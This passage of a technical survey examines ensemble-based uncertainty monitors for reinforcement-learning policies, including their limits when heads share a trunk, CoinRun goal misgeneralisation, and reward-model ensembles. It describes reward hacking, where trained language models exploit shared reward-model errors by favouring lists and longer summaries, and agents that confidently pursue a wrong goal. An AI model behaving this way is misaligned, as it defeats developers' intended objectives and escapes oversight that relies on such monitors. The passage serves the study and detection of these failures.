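Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the decomposition but argue that its two terms do not measure what people use them to measure.

One objection to mutual information is that it is too low when the learner knows nothing. Suppose that in a very large ensemble, the heads' probabilities for "right" are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Wimmer and colleagues say this is the usual way to represent complete ignorance, so epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum. But the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, almost exactly the same as for the four heads with mild preferences. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the heads are certain of right and the other half are certain of left. Wimmer and colleagues find this odd, since a learner that has ruled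 out everything except two extremes seems to know a good deal.

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, restate the problem using a coin of unknown bias. They ask whether uncertainty should be greatest when every degree of bias is equally plausible, or when the coin is certain to land the same way every time but nobody knows which way. They think either answer can be right, depending on the circumstances. They argue that confident, conflicting predictions tend to arise when the training data contain a shortcut, and an experiment with coloured digits supports this. However, a shortcut doesn't always produce conflict, because all the ensemble members may learn the same one.

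A measure that peaks at confident conflict seems more useful for telling the two failures apart than one that peaks at ignorance. Heads would conflict confidently if some had learned to seek the coin and others the wall, and someone should then check which is right. For the evenly spread heads, the remaining 0.72 bits still appear as within-head uncertainty. But the objection does mean that low disagreement alone should not be treated as evidence that the heads are confident.

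Mutual information also gives different values to equal gaps in probability, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists as one of the measure's faults. If one head gives "right" a probability of 0.45 and another gives it 0.55, the mutual information is 0.007 bits. If they give 0.05 and 0.15, it is 0.021 bits, about three times as much, though the gap is the same. This could be defended, since one head in the second pair gives "right" three times the probability that the other does.

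Anyone who wants equal gaps to count equally can use variances instead. The approach in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives each possible answer its own uncertainty. In the variance form of this approach, the total for an action a is

p̄(a) · (1 − p̄(a)) = (1/K) Σ_k p_k(a) · (1 − p_k(a)) + (1/K) Σ_k (p_k(a) − p̄(a))²

With variance, both pairs of heads have a disagreement of 0.0025. For the heads that give 0.95 and 0.05, the variance is 0.0475 within heads and 0.2025 between them. For those that give 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.16 within heads and 0.09 between them. The separate values for each action also show which actions the heads disagree about, which helps when there are many. The objection about ignorance still applies to the variance version, because its disagreement is 0.083 for the evenly spread heads and 0.25 for the heads that are certain of opposite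 actions.

Another difficulty is that within-head uncertainty depends on what the heads have learned. Wimmer and colleagues point out that it is an average over the learner's current beliefs and gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the actual randomness. A head may give 0.5 to each action because they are equally good, or because it has learned nothing about the situation. If every head does this, within-head uncertainty is 1 bit in either case. *An Isotropic Approach* cites work in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty became little better than random once the data contained real ambiguity, such as equally good actions.

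Recalibrating the outputs can't fully separate the two measures. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a method with two parameters, each aimed mainly at one kind of uncertainty, but says that adjusting either parameter inevitably affects the other kind too. Treating the numbers only as descriptions of the heads avoids part of this problem. Within-head uncertainty then means only that individual heads are undecided. It doesn't imply that the world is random or that more training wouldn't help, so a monitor can't use it to conclude directly why the heads are undecided.

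The most recent objection applies particularly to small ensembles. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show that some combinations of within-head uncertainty and disagreement cannot occur when the number of members is limited. They prove where the boundary lies for two classes and use simulations to support the result for more than two.

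Suppose four heads give "right" an average probability of 0.975, which has an entropy of 0.17 bits. They disagree most when three are certain of "right" and the fourth gives it 0.9. The heads' own entropies then average 0.12 bits, all of it from the fourth head, which leaves only 0.05 bits of disagreement. Ten heads with the same average could reach about 0.09 bits. A monitor on a confident policy may therefore show low disagreement partly because it has few heads, and four heads may be unable to reach a threshold that works for ten.

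Christensen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with about 4 to 41 million weights and tested how well each measure detected images from three classes left out of training. Larger networks were more accurate, but disagreement made up a smaller share of their total uncertainty, falling to roughly 20% in the largest. Contrary to the usual interpretation, the within-member term often detected the unfamiliar classes better than disagreement did. Adding members improved detection with both measures and raised the share due to disagreement.

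These objections weaken the standard interpretation of the decomposition, but it can still be useful. A monitor should record both measures and the number of heads, and should not assume that disagreement is always the better sign of an unfamiliar situation.

### What knowing the right answer adds

During testing, a developer often knows what the agent should have done. This makes it possible to measure error directly and to see what the uncertainty measures leave out. Let y be the correct answer written as probabilities, with 1 for the right action and 0 for the others. The average squared error of the heads splits as follows:

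(1/K) Σ_k ‖p_k − y‖² = ‖p̄ − y‖² + (1/K) Σ_k ‖p_k − p̄‖²

The double bars mean that you square the difference for each action and add up the squares. The term ‖p̄ − y‖² is the squared bias, which measures how far the average of the heads is from the truth. The last term is the variance, which measures how far the heads are from their own average. You need to know y to calculate the bias but not the variance.

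The four heads that all give 0.95 to "right" have a squared bias of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 if right is correct. If the coin is on the left, the squared bias is 0.95² + 0.95² = 1.805, 361 times as much. The variance is zero in both cases, so when all the heads share a confident misgeneralisation, their error is entirely bias and their disagreement contains no information about it.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues applied a split of this kind to language models. They wanted to know whether the models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. The idea goes back to a blog post by one of the researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), which reported that people judged more intelligent animals, organisations and machines to be less coherent. *The Hot Mess of AI* replaces those judgements with a measurement:

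Error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means a model makes the same mistake every time, while values near 1 mean its errors come almost entirely from inconsistency.

The variance here is across repeated attempts by one fixed model, not across heads. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each, for a total of 30 answers. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were all available in summer 2025, on questions about science, general knowledge and safety-related behaviour. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they ran each model 30 times on 500 tasks and recorded which automatic tests its code passed.

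The most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had no consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

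They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. This experiment is the closest of theirs to a policy that acts in a sequence, but the networks learned from an algorithm that always pursued the intended goal, and the task contained no shortcut.

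Critics object mainly to the word "incoherence". The LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* notes that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, while a model that almost never errs could count as highly incoherent if its few errors are inconsistent. One commenter on the post says the definition has little to do with being an incoherent reasoner. Another points out that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, which would also count as incoherence. The agent that runs right instead of seeking the coin also comes up as an example of highly coherent behaviour.

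One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. The team revised its blog post to say that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors, not how many errors a model makes or how consistent it is when it succeeds. They defended the measure itself, arguing that a model whose errors are mostly inconsistent is less likely to pursue a wrong goal steadily across many runs.

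The arithmetic supports the critics' objection to the name. If a piece of code passes a certain test in a fraction q of runs, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). These add up to 1 − q, so the error incoherence for that test, which is the variance's share of that total, is q. Over many tests, it is in effect the chance that a test which failed in one run would pass in another. This indicates whether trying again would help, but it does not describe how the model behaved during the run.

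*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that models answer less consistently when they reason for longer. Harder questions could cause both, so the original researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less consistent, with about the same accuracy. According to the critique, however, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one. The pattern might then come from the questions and not from the models.

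Even if the finding holds, it does not carry over directly to an ensemble head, because variation between runs is closer to within-head uncertainty than to disagreement, at least for a single decision. If every head gave each action a probability of 0.5, the policy would vary a great deal between runs even though the heads agreed. It would behave almost identically in every run if it had two firmly opposed heads and always followed the same one, despite the high disagreement.

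The Hot Mess measure can also misclassify dithering as bias. On SWE-bench, a model that reached the limit of 250 messages or one hour counted as having left the code unchanged. If a model switched back and forth between two possible repairs until it reached the limit in all 30 runs, it would fail the same tests every time. Its errors would be pure bias, just like those of a model that confidently made the same wrong repair every time. So would those of an agent that moved back and forth between two exits in every episode, because the score records only that it never reached either one.

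## What is lost when the heads share a trunk

If every head makes the same mistake, measuring their disagreement will not reveal it. Full networks can share mistakes too, but a shared trunk adds another cause, because all the heads use the same features.

### Differences that never reach the heads

Each head receives only the trunk's features φ(x), not the observation x itself. Suppose that two observations x and x′ differ only in something the trunk ignores, so that φ(x) = φ(x′). Then, for every head k,

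h_k(φ(x)) = h_k(φ(x′))

and the heads disagree about x exactly as much as they disagree about x′. If x is a familiar scene and x′ an unfamiliar one, nothing computed from the heads' outputs can distinguish them, however many heads there are. Five full networks would escape this limit if just one of them had learned a feature that differs between the scenes.

A trunk rarely gives two different scenes identical features. More often, it keeps a weak trace of the difference, which the heads may have learned to ignore because it didn't help in training. How far this applies to the coin in CoinRun depends on what that agent's trunk learned.

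Sharing also has a cost when the trunk discards nothing. If training had started from other random weights, it would have produced a different trunk, and the predictions in unfamiliar situations might have been different as well. For a prediction f(x), the total variation over possible trainings is

Var(f) = E[Var(f | trunk)] + Var(E[f | trunk])

The first term is the variation among heads on the same trunk, averaged over trunks. The second is the variation from one trunk to another. A deep ensemble samples both, since each member has its own trunk. An ensemble head has a single trunk, so it estimates the first term but gives no information about the second.

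### The arithmetic of shared error

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) give formulas for how shared error affects an ensemble. Their models score a language model's answers, but the algebra applies to any group of numerical predictions.

Let J members estimate the same quantity, and let e_j be the error of member j. Each error has variance s², and r is the average correlation between the errors of two members. When r is zero or positive, it helps to split each error into a part c that all the members share and a part u_j of the member's own:

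e_j = c + u_j, with Var(c) = r·s² and Var(u_j) = (1 − r)·s²

Averaging the members divides the variance of the individual parts by J but leaves the shared part untouched. The expected squared error of the ensemble's average is therefore

r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/J = s² · (1 + (J − 1)r)/J

The shared part moves every member equally, so it cancels out of the disagreement, measured here as variance:

Expected disagreement = s² · (1 − r) · (J − 1)/J

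These two quantities always add up to s². If the members' accuracy stays the same but their errors become more alike, the ensemble's error grows by as much as its disagreement shrinks. The table shows this for five members with s² = 1. Its last column gives how many members with unrelated errors would produce an equally accurate average.

| Correlation r | Expected disagreement | Squared error of the average | Equivalent independent members |
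|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As r rises from 0 to 0.9, disagreement falls to a tenth of its initial value while the error rises 4.6-fold. At r = 0.9, going from five heads to 100 lowers the error only from 0.92 to 0.90, because the error can never fall below r·s².

The formulas assume that all members use the same scale, that their errors have equal variance and average zero over the situations considered, and that any constant offset in a given situation is the same for every member. Heads with identical architectures probably come close to meeting the scale and variance conditions. The zero-average assumption is much less safe after a distribution shift. If every head keeps favouring "right" in levels where the coin is on the left, the errors have the same direction across those levels and don't average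 to zero. A constant error b shared by all heads adds b² to the squared error of their average but nothing to their disagreement, so the table would understate the problem. The shift may also change the correlation r, which would make a value measured on familiar levels misleading.

A monitor also cannot work out the shared error from the heads' outputs. Suppose five heads estimate the coming return at 6.8, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2. They would give these numbers if the true return were 7 and they were nearly right, but also if it were 2 and they were all about 5 too high. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any amount to the true value and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the outputs unchanged. Only outside evidence, such as the return the agent actually gets, can reveal the shared error.

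When the researchers audited real evaluators, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent members, an average correlation of about 0.56. The evaluators were separate models with no shared trunk. However, the researchers measured errors against another learned evaluator, and they show that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel, so the true correlation may have been lower.

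*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared language models' predictions with people's answers. Six models from four families predicted how respondents in 12 countries had answered 60 survey questions. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and this shared part didn't show up in their disagreement. Zerhoudi then estimated the typical error on each question from seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, on a scale where 1 is the whole population. Disagreement didn't change, because the correction moved all six models by the same amount.

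Any error common to two predictions cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Zerhoudi tested how well disagreement identified predictions that were off by more than ten percentage points. The area under the ROC curve was 0.71 for single countries and 0.87 for the difference between two countries. The same might hold for heads that predict returns, though this extrapolates from surveys to policies. If the heads all overestimate the return by the same amount whether the agent goes left or right, the comparison between the two is unaffected. Their disagreement about that comparison could then be a better guide to error than their disagreement about either return.

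### Ranking errors and sizing them

An uncertainty estimate ranks errors well if it is larger when the error is larger. It sizes them well if its value also shows how large the error is likely to be. An estimate that always equals a tenth of the true error ranks errors perfectly but sizes them badly, because it is always ten times too small.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the existing ensemble head of RWM-U, Li, Krause and Hutter's learned simulator of a four-legged robot, on both counts. Five heads share a recurrent trunk, which keeps a memory from one time step to the next, and each predicts the robot's next state as 45 numbers, including joint positions and speeds. The trunk holds about 89% of each ensemble member's parameters. RWM-U is meant for training policies, and it subtracts the heads' disagreement from a policy's reward to discourage the policy from exploiting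 places where the simulator is unreliable.

Singh ran the published model on ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each. For forecasts of up to 100 steps (two seconds of motion), disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error. A rank correlation compares only the order of two sets of values and equals 1 if the orders match. Errors tend to grow with time, so a simple count of the steps can also rank them, but disagreement ranked them better. Part of the 0.90 still comes from that growth and from differences between whole trajectories. With both removed, an ordinary correlation at 100 steps was about 0.39.

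The five heads' predictions were spread far too narrowly. Singh measured one-sigma coverage, the share of true values that lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, using the spread among the heads as the standard deviation. If errors are normally distributed, a calibrated spread covers 68%. The published model covered 4.6% at 100 steps, and its spread would have needed to be about 31 times larger to reach 68%.

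The shared trunk is only one of the causes. To forecast 100 steps, the model has to use its own predictions as inputs. The published code averages the five heads' predictions after each step and gives that average to all of them, so their differences never accumulate. For example, a robot might move 1.1 cm per step while the heads predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 cm. If each head continued from its own prediction, the forecasts after 100 steps would range from 80 to 120 cm, with a standard deviation of about 14 cm, which is larger than the 10 cm error of their average. If all five restart from the average at every step, the forecasts at step 100 range only from 99.8 to 100.2 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.14 cm, but their average is still 10 cm off.

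Singh tried both procedures on the published model and on rebuilt versions with either a shared trunk or five full networks. The table gives one-sigma coverage at 100 steps.

| Ensemble | All members continue from the average | Each continues from its own prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Published model, shared trunk | 4.6% | 33% |
| Rebuilt, shared trunk | 8.2% | 46% |
| Rebuilt, five full networks | 15.3% | 60% |

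In the rebuilt models with a shared trunk, letting each member continue from its own prediction instead of the average added 38 percentage points. Replacing the shared trunk with five full networks added 7 points when all members continued from the average, and 14 when each continued from its own prediction. Averaging at every step therefore hurt more than sharing the trunk. These figures come from only four independent trajectories, taken from two episodes that Singh had kept out of training.

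When all members continued from the average, the full networks' error was 5.2 times their spread at 100 steps, compared with 10.5 times for the shared trunk. A calibrated ensemble would have a ratio of 0.8. About 71% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from a wider spread and the rest from better predictions. The full networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters and were trained on the data in different orders, which could account for some of the wider spread. With parameter counts matched, the improvement was a factor of 1.8, too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. The factor of two is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of sharing the trunk in this model than to a measurement of that effect alone.

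A policy monitor would avoid the averaging problem, because the real environment supplies a new observation at every step. The 4.6% is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor would perform, and the single-step results are more relevant. Over one step, the rebuilt shared-trunk ensemble covered 36% of outcomes and the five full networks covered 50%. Sharing a trunk still reduced coverage, but the separate networks were overconfident too. Singh points out that some of the error may come from the kind of model itself, which variation among models of that kind would not reveal.

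A single multiplier can't correct the published model's spread at every forecast length, because the factor needed grows from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This restored one-sigma coverage, but at 100 steps only 84% of values fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Results were mixed for rebuilt models tested on episodes they had never seen. Picking out the most doubtful moments for review doesn't require this correction, nor does setting an alarm threshold, which can be based on values observed in testing.

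Singh also found a fault in the within-head uncertainty, which had nothing to do with the trunk. Each head predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next state y. The code's training loss draws a random value from that prediction and squares its distance from y, which on average gives

(μ − y)² + σ²

This is smallest at σ = 0, so training pushes σ towards zero however noisy the data are. On artificial data with known noise, σ came out about 22 times too small. With the usual likelihood loss, the typical level of σ was nearly right, but σ still tracked changes in the noise poorly. The loss function can therefore produce very low within-head uncertainty, and designers should rule out this cause before they interpret low uncertainty as confidence.

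The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. Singh used a published model rather than training a policy, and no record shows which data that model learned from, so the test episodes may have been among them. The tests also didn't include anything as unfamiliar as a new kind of object or a moved goal. The correlation of 0.90 is good evidence that heads on one trunk can rank errors under roughly familiar conditions. If a shift caused all five heads to make the same mistake, the ranking could fail.

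### Reward models with shared and separate starting points

Reward models give some evidence about larger shifts. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to score new ones. Developers then train a language model to produce high-scoring responses. As its scores improve, its responses become less like those in the reward model's training data, and it may exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models helps if its members make different mistakes on these unfamiliar responses.

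In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on new responses, especially if they came from different copies. Two reward models from different copies picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

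The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models fine-tuned from different pretrained copies with ensembles of five fine-tuned from the same copy. In one test, each ensemble picked the best of many candidate summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared the pick with a summary from the language model's starting version. The pick won 90% of the time with different copies, 87.3% with the same copy and 85.3% with a single reward model, on average. The larger model was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it could have shared their errors. A separate evaluator without that training also favoured the ensemble with different copies on this task, but on a dialogue task the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant.

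The less diverse ensembles still consisted of five complete networks, and fine-tuning could change every layer. Heads on a frozen trunk can differ even less, so they could well lose more, although this experiment didn't test that.

Even reward models that were pretrained separately shared important errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model against the diverse ensemble, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training against another ensemble doubled the length of summaries. All the reward models involved scored these habits highly, so combining them did not prevent the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses. Far from the training data, however, the members can agree because they all extrapolate in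 the same wrong way. They suggest that epinets may have the same weakness.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result for heads that share a trunk in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They trained three linear heads together with one shared trunk and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. When scored by a larger reward model, a language model trained this way did about as well as one trained with three complete reward models. The shared version also needed only one pass through the training data, whereas the complete models had three.

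That experiment shows that the lowest of three scores is a useful training signal, but not that disagreement identifies errors. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work by Gleave and Irving, who found that linear heads on a shared trunk improved calibration but that the heads' uncertainty was only weakly related to the model's error. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that their results differ because they studied more open-ended questions, whereas Gleave and Irving studied summaries.

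Sharing a trunk is still tempting because it takes less compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads on a frozen language model with about two billion parameters.

The model and its ten heads take up 9.34 GB, while *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* puts ten complete reward models at roughly 90 GB. Each head has 2,048 trainable parameters, for a total of 20,480. Linear heads on a frozen trunk tend towards the same solution as they train, so their disagreement may depend on when training stops.

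*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses slightly deeper heads and penalises each one for moving away from its own random starting weights, which helps to keep the heads different from one another. Its experiments suggest that the size and starting point of the underlying model matter more than other design choices. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for scoring responses, whereas most earlier work started from general-purpose models. The choice of trunk may therefore matter more than the design of the ensemble heads.

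### The case for a larger single network

Some researchers doubt that even full ensembles provide special information. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a larger single network can match an ensemble's accuracy and its uncertainty estimates after a distribution shift. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into its members' disagreement and their average uncertainty, using the variance form given earlier, summed over all possible answers.

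They then tested 13 kinds of image-classifying ensemble on familiar images and on shifted ones, such as blurred pictures or pictures of the same objects from another collection. As expected, the members disagreed more on the shifted images. But when they compared images with the same average member uncertainty, the members disagreed by almost the same amount on familiar and shifted images. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Disagreement was therefore of very little further help in detecting unfamiliar images once the members' own uncertainty was known.

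The researchers also compared an ensemble of four medium-sized networks with one wider network that had nearly the same squared error. Both improved on a single medium-sized network, largely on the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. High disagreement on an image may therefore mainly indicate that a larger network would do better on it.

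Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, and they note that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. Their shifted images showed the same classes of object as the training images, so their results apply less directly to a new kind of object, or to a familiar object that no longer marks the goal.

Later evidence is divided. In image-classification experiments by Christensen and colleagues in 2026, uncertainty within members often detected unfamiliar classes better than disagreement between them did, which supports the sceptics. The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues found a clear advantage for deep ensembles on images from very different collections, but answering the sceptics fairly would require a comparison with a larger single network of equal accuracy. In Zerhoudi's survey study, the random variation in each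 model's own answers, pooled over all six models, predicted errors as well as disagreement between the models did. For five of the six models taken alone, this variation was little better than chance, while disagreement remained useful. Having several models helped in that study, though measuring their disagreement wasn't the only way to benefit from them.

The most useful pattern for a policy monitor is confident heads that favour different actions, which would be an exception to the relationship Abe and colleagues found. Their results don't rule out such cases, but a designer can't assume they will be common, particularly when the heads share a trunk.

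The sceptical argument also changes when the extra heads need little compute. Using a larger network would mean training a new policy, which doesn't help someone who has to monitor an existing one. The heads should instead be compared with the entropy of the existing policy's action probabilities, which requires no extra training and almost no computation. Ensemble heads are worth adding only if their disagreement identifies failures that this entropy misses.

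## When a policy is confidently wrong: what the heads can see

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested how well a policy's own action probabilities reveal a wrong goal. They took a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the wall, let it ask for help whenever it was uncertain, and recorded when it asked and how often it reached the coin.

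### Asking for help in CoinRun

The researchers trained one agent on the original levels, where the coin is always at the far right, and another on levels with the coin in random places. The second agent served as the expert. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, the agent either chose its own action or asked the expert to choose for it.

They tried five signals for when to ask, which all use the action probabilities or the scores that softmax turns into probabilities:

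- the probability of the most probable action
- the highest score
- the probability of the action the agent actually drew
- the score of that action
- the entropy of the action probabilities

The agent asked for help when the entropy was above a threshold, or when one of the other values was below its threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using the agent's behaviour on the original levels. For example, the highest probability fell below its 20th-percentile threshold on 20% of the steps there. With the same threshold on levels with a moved coin, the agent asked for help on very nearly 20% of steps, and other percentiles gave similar matches. This suggests that moving the coin hardly changed how often the agent was uncertain, though the comparison isn't exact because the expert's help also changed which situations the agent met.

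The agent always did better with help, and the five signals performed about equally well. But it rarely asked for help when it reached the coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked at the far wall, after running past the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent expected the level to end there with a reward. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended when the agent reached the end of the level, so it had almost no experience of standing at the wall while the game went on.

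Since the action probabilities gave such late warnings, the researchers also tried an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD. It learns to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere and rates a new observation as more anomalous the farther it lands from the centre. One version received the raw image, and the other received the agent's features from the layer just before its output. The version that used features did clearly better than the five signals, while the one that used images did only slightly better, perhaps because a coin covers very few pixels.

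An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than one using any of the five signals and about as well as one using either detector. This is probably because random requests start earlier. If an agent passes the coin on step 50 of a 100-step episode and asks ten times at random, about five requests will come before the coin. If it asks only at the wall, all ten come too late, and the expert has to bring it back one step at a time. The detector that used features also asked throughout the level, but the researchers found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the five signals may therefore have come from asking earlier rather than from recognising that the coin was in an unusual place.

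### Whether the features include the coin

To find out how much room there was for improvement, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison methods directly on levels with randomly placed coins, which a real monitor wouldn't have. Both methods used reinforcement learning to learn when to hand control to the expert, one from the raw image and the other from only the agent's features. Both did far better than every other method, including random requests, and even beat the expert acting alone, but they asked for help at very different times.

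| What the method received | Help sought with the coin present | Help sought with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Given the image, the method learned to call the expert when the coin appeared. Given only the agent's features, it called the expert mainly near ledges, and its calls didn't seem to depend on where the coin was. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so calling the expert there was a good strategy even without detecting coins. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all.

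The evidence for this is good but indirect. Reinforcement learning optimises for reward, so if asking near ledges earned nearly as much as asking at coins, the method may never have learned to use a weak trace of the coin. The ledge strategy also doesn't obviously explain why the method asked less often when the coin was present. A more direct test would be to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the features whether the coin is in view, but the researchers did not do this.

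They also studied only one agent, and others may differ. Langosco and colleagues' original agent missed the coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so its features probably did contain some information about the coin.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) later compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control, in 19 environments and with more than 2,600 trained decision rules. No method was consistently best, and the rules the methods found fell well short of the best possible ones, which the paper attributes to the simplicity of the rules considered. The benchmark covers unfamiliar tasks in general, so it doesn't show how well the methods detect wrong goals.

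### What carries over to an ensemble head

Trinh and colleagues studied a policy with one action head, so they could not measure disagreement between heads. Their finding about the features still matters for any ensemble head on that trunk, because if the features are the same with and without the coin, every head's output is too. The comparison method that used the features was in effect such a head. Unlike a monitor, it trained on levels with moved coins and earned reward for asking for help at useful moments. If even this method did not use the coin, heads trained only on the original levels are unlikely to do so.

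The results for the five signals carry over less directly. Within-head uncertainty is much like the entropy of one action head, so it would probably also stay low at the coin. But if the trunk had kept information about the coin, the heads might disagree about which action to take there, even though each was confident.

Even if the features don't encode the coin, the heads might disagree at the wall. The trunk must represent the end of the level well enough for the agent to navigate, and training gave the heads almost no examples of what to do once the agent was there. This is an inference, since nobody has put several heads on this agent. The disagreement would warn a monitor, but only after the agent had passed the coin, which is too late if the mistake can't be undone.

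Designers could avoid the problem with the features by splitting the network earlier or giving each head its own view of the image. The image-based comparison method shows that the image contained the necessary information. But access to the image isn't enough by itself. The anomaly detector also received the whole image and hardly improved on the action probabilities, because it had no means of giving a few coin-coloured pixels more weight than the background.

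### Confident conflict over coloured digits

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to the way image classifiers fail when they rely on a feature that predicts the label only in training. Such shortcuts are easier to study in classifiers, where an experimenter can control exactly how reliable the shortcut is.

In their 2025 experiment, Wimmer and colleagues sorted images of handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9). To create a shortcut, they coloured the images red, green or blue according to class. In a subtler version, they coloured just one pixel in the corner. They trained three separate small networks on each set of 10,000 images and tested them on uncoloured zeros, a digit missing from the training data.

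With three classes, disagreement is greatest when each network is certain of a different one. Their average prediction then gives every class a probability of 1/3, and its entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits comes entirely from disagreement. The table compares how the networks behaved on the zeros with their accuracy on uncoloured images of the digits they had trained on.

| Shortcut | Training images that had it | Accuracy on familiar digits without colour | Predictions for the zeros |
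|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% | Mixed, with few full conflicts |
| Coloured image | 50% | 95% | Some confident conflict |
| Coloured image | 95% | 67% | Confident, near-maximal conflict |
| Coloured image | 100% | 41% | Confident, near-maximal conflict |
| Coloured pixel | 95% | 67% | Weaker conflict |
| Coloured pixel | 100% | 68% | Conflict that faded with more training |

The accuracies for the coloured pixel are uncertain by about 11 percentage points. The published uncertainty distributions cover only the least confident fifth of predictions, although the paper describes the conflict as affecting most of the zeros.

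An ensemble can contain networks that are each confident but contradict one another. The entropy of any single network would not reveal this conflict. Wimmer and colleagues explain that at most one of the contradictory networks can have learned the true rule, so the others must have learned something spurious.

The accuracy figures suggest a more specific explanation. When every training image was coloured, accuracy on uncoloured images was only 41%, compared with 33% for guessing. The networks had apparently learned little about the digits' shapes and had all learned the same shortcut based on colour. That shortcut couldn't be used on uncoloured images, and the networks hadn't been trained on what to do without it, so each did something different.

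If this is right, the wrong colour would have had the opposite effect from no colour. Networks that classify by colour would all confidently put a red 7 in the class for 1 to 3, so their disagreement would be close to zero. This is a prediction, because Wimmer and colleagues tested only uncoloured images. But a CoinRun level with a moved coin is more like a red 7 than an uncoloured digit, because the wall at the right-hand end is still there and an agent that relies on it still has a clear direction to follow. The wall stops indicating what to do only at the end of the level, which is where the agent in Trinh and colleagues' study usually asked for help.

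Conflict can also disappear during training. When every training image had the coloured pixel, the networks disagreed at first and then began to agree again, which Wimmer and colleagues call a sort of model collapse. Accuracy on images without the pixel did not clearly improve over the same period, ranging from 56% to 68%, so the renewed agreement was no sign that the networks had learned the right rule.

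Ensembles of five networks also disagreed strongly after training on coloured images. With three classes, the most even split of five networks is two, two and one, which still has 96% of the maximum disagreement. The coloured pixel caused less disagreement than full colouring but more than no shortcut.

All these ensembles consisted of full networks, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with heads on a shared trunk.

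### How often another seed changes the goal

Retraining a policy while changing only the random seed shows how often ensemble members could be expected to learn different goals. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents this way, in batches with different goals and backgrounds.

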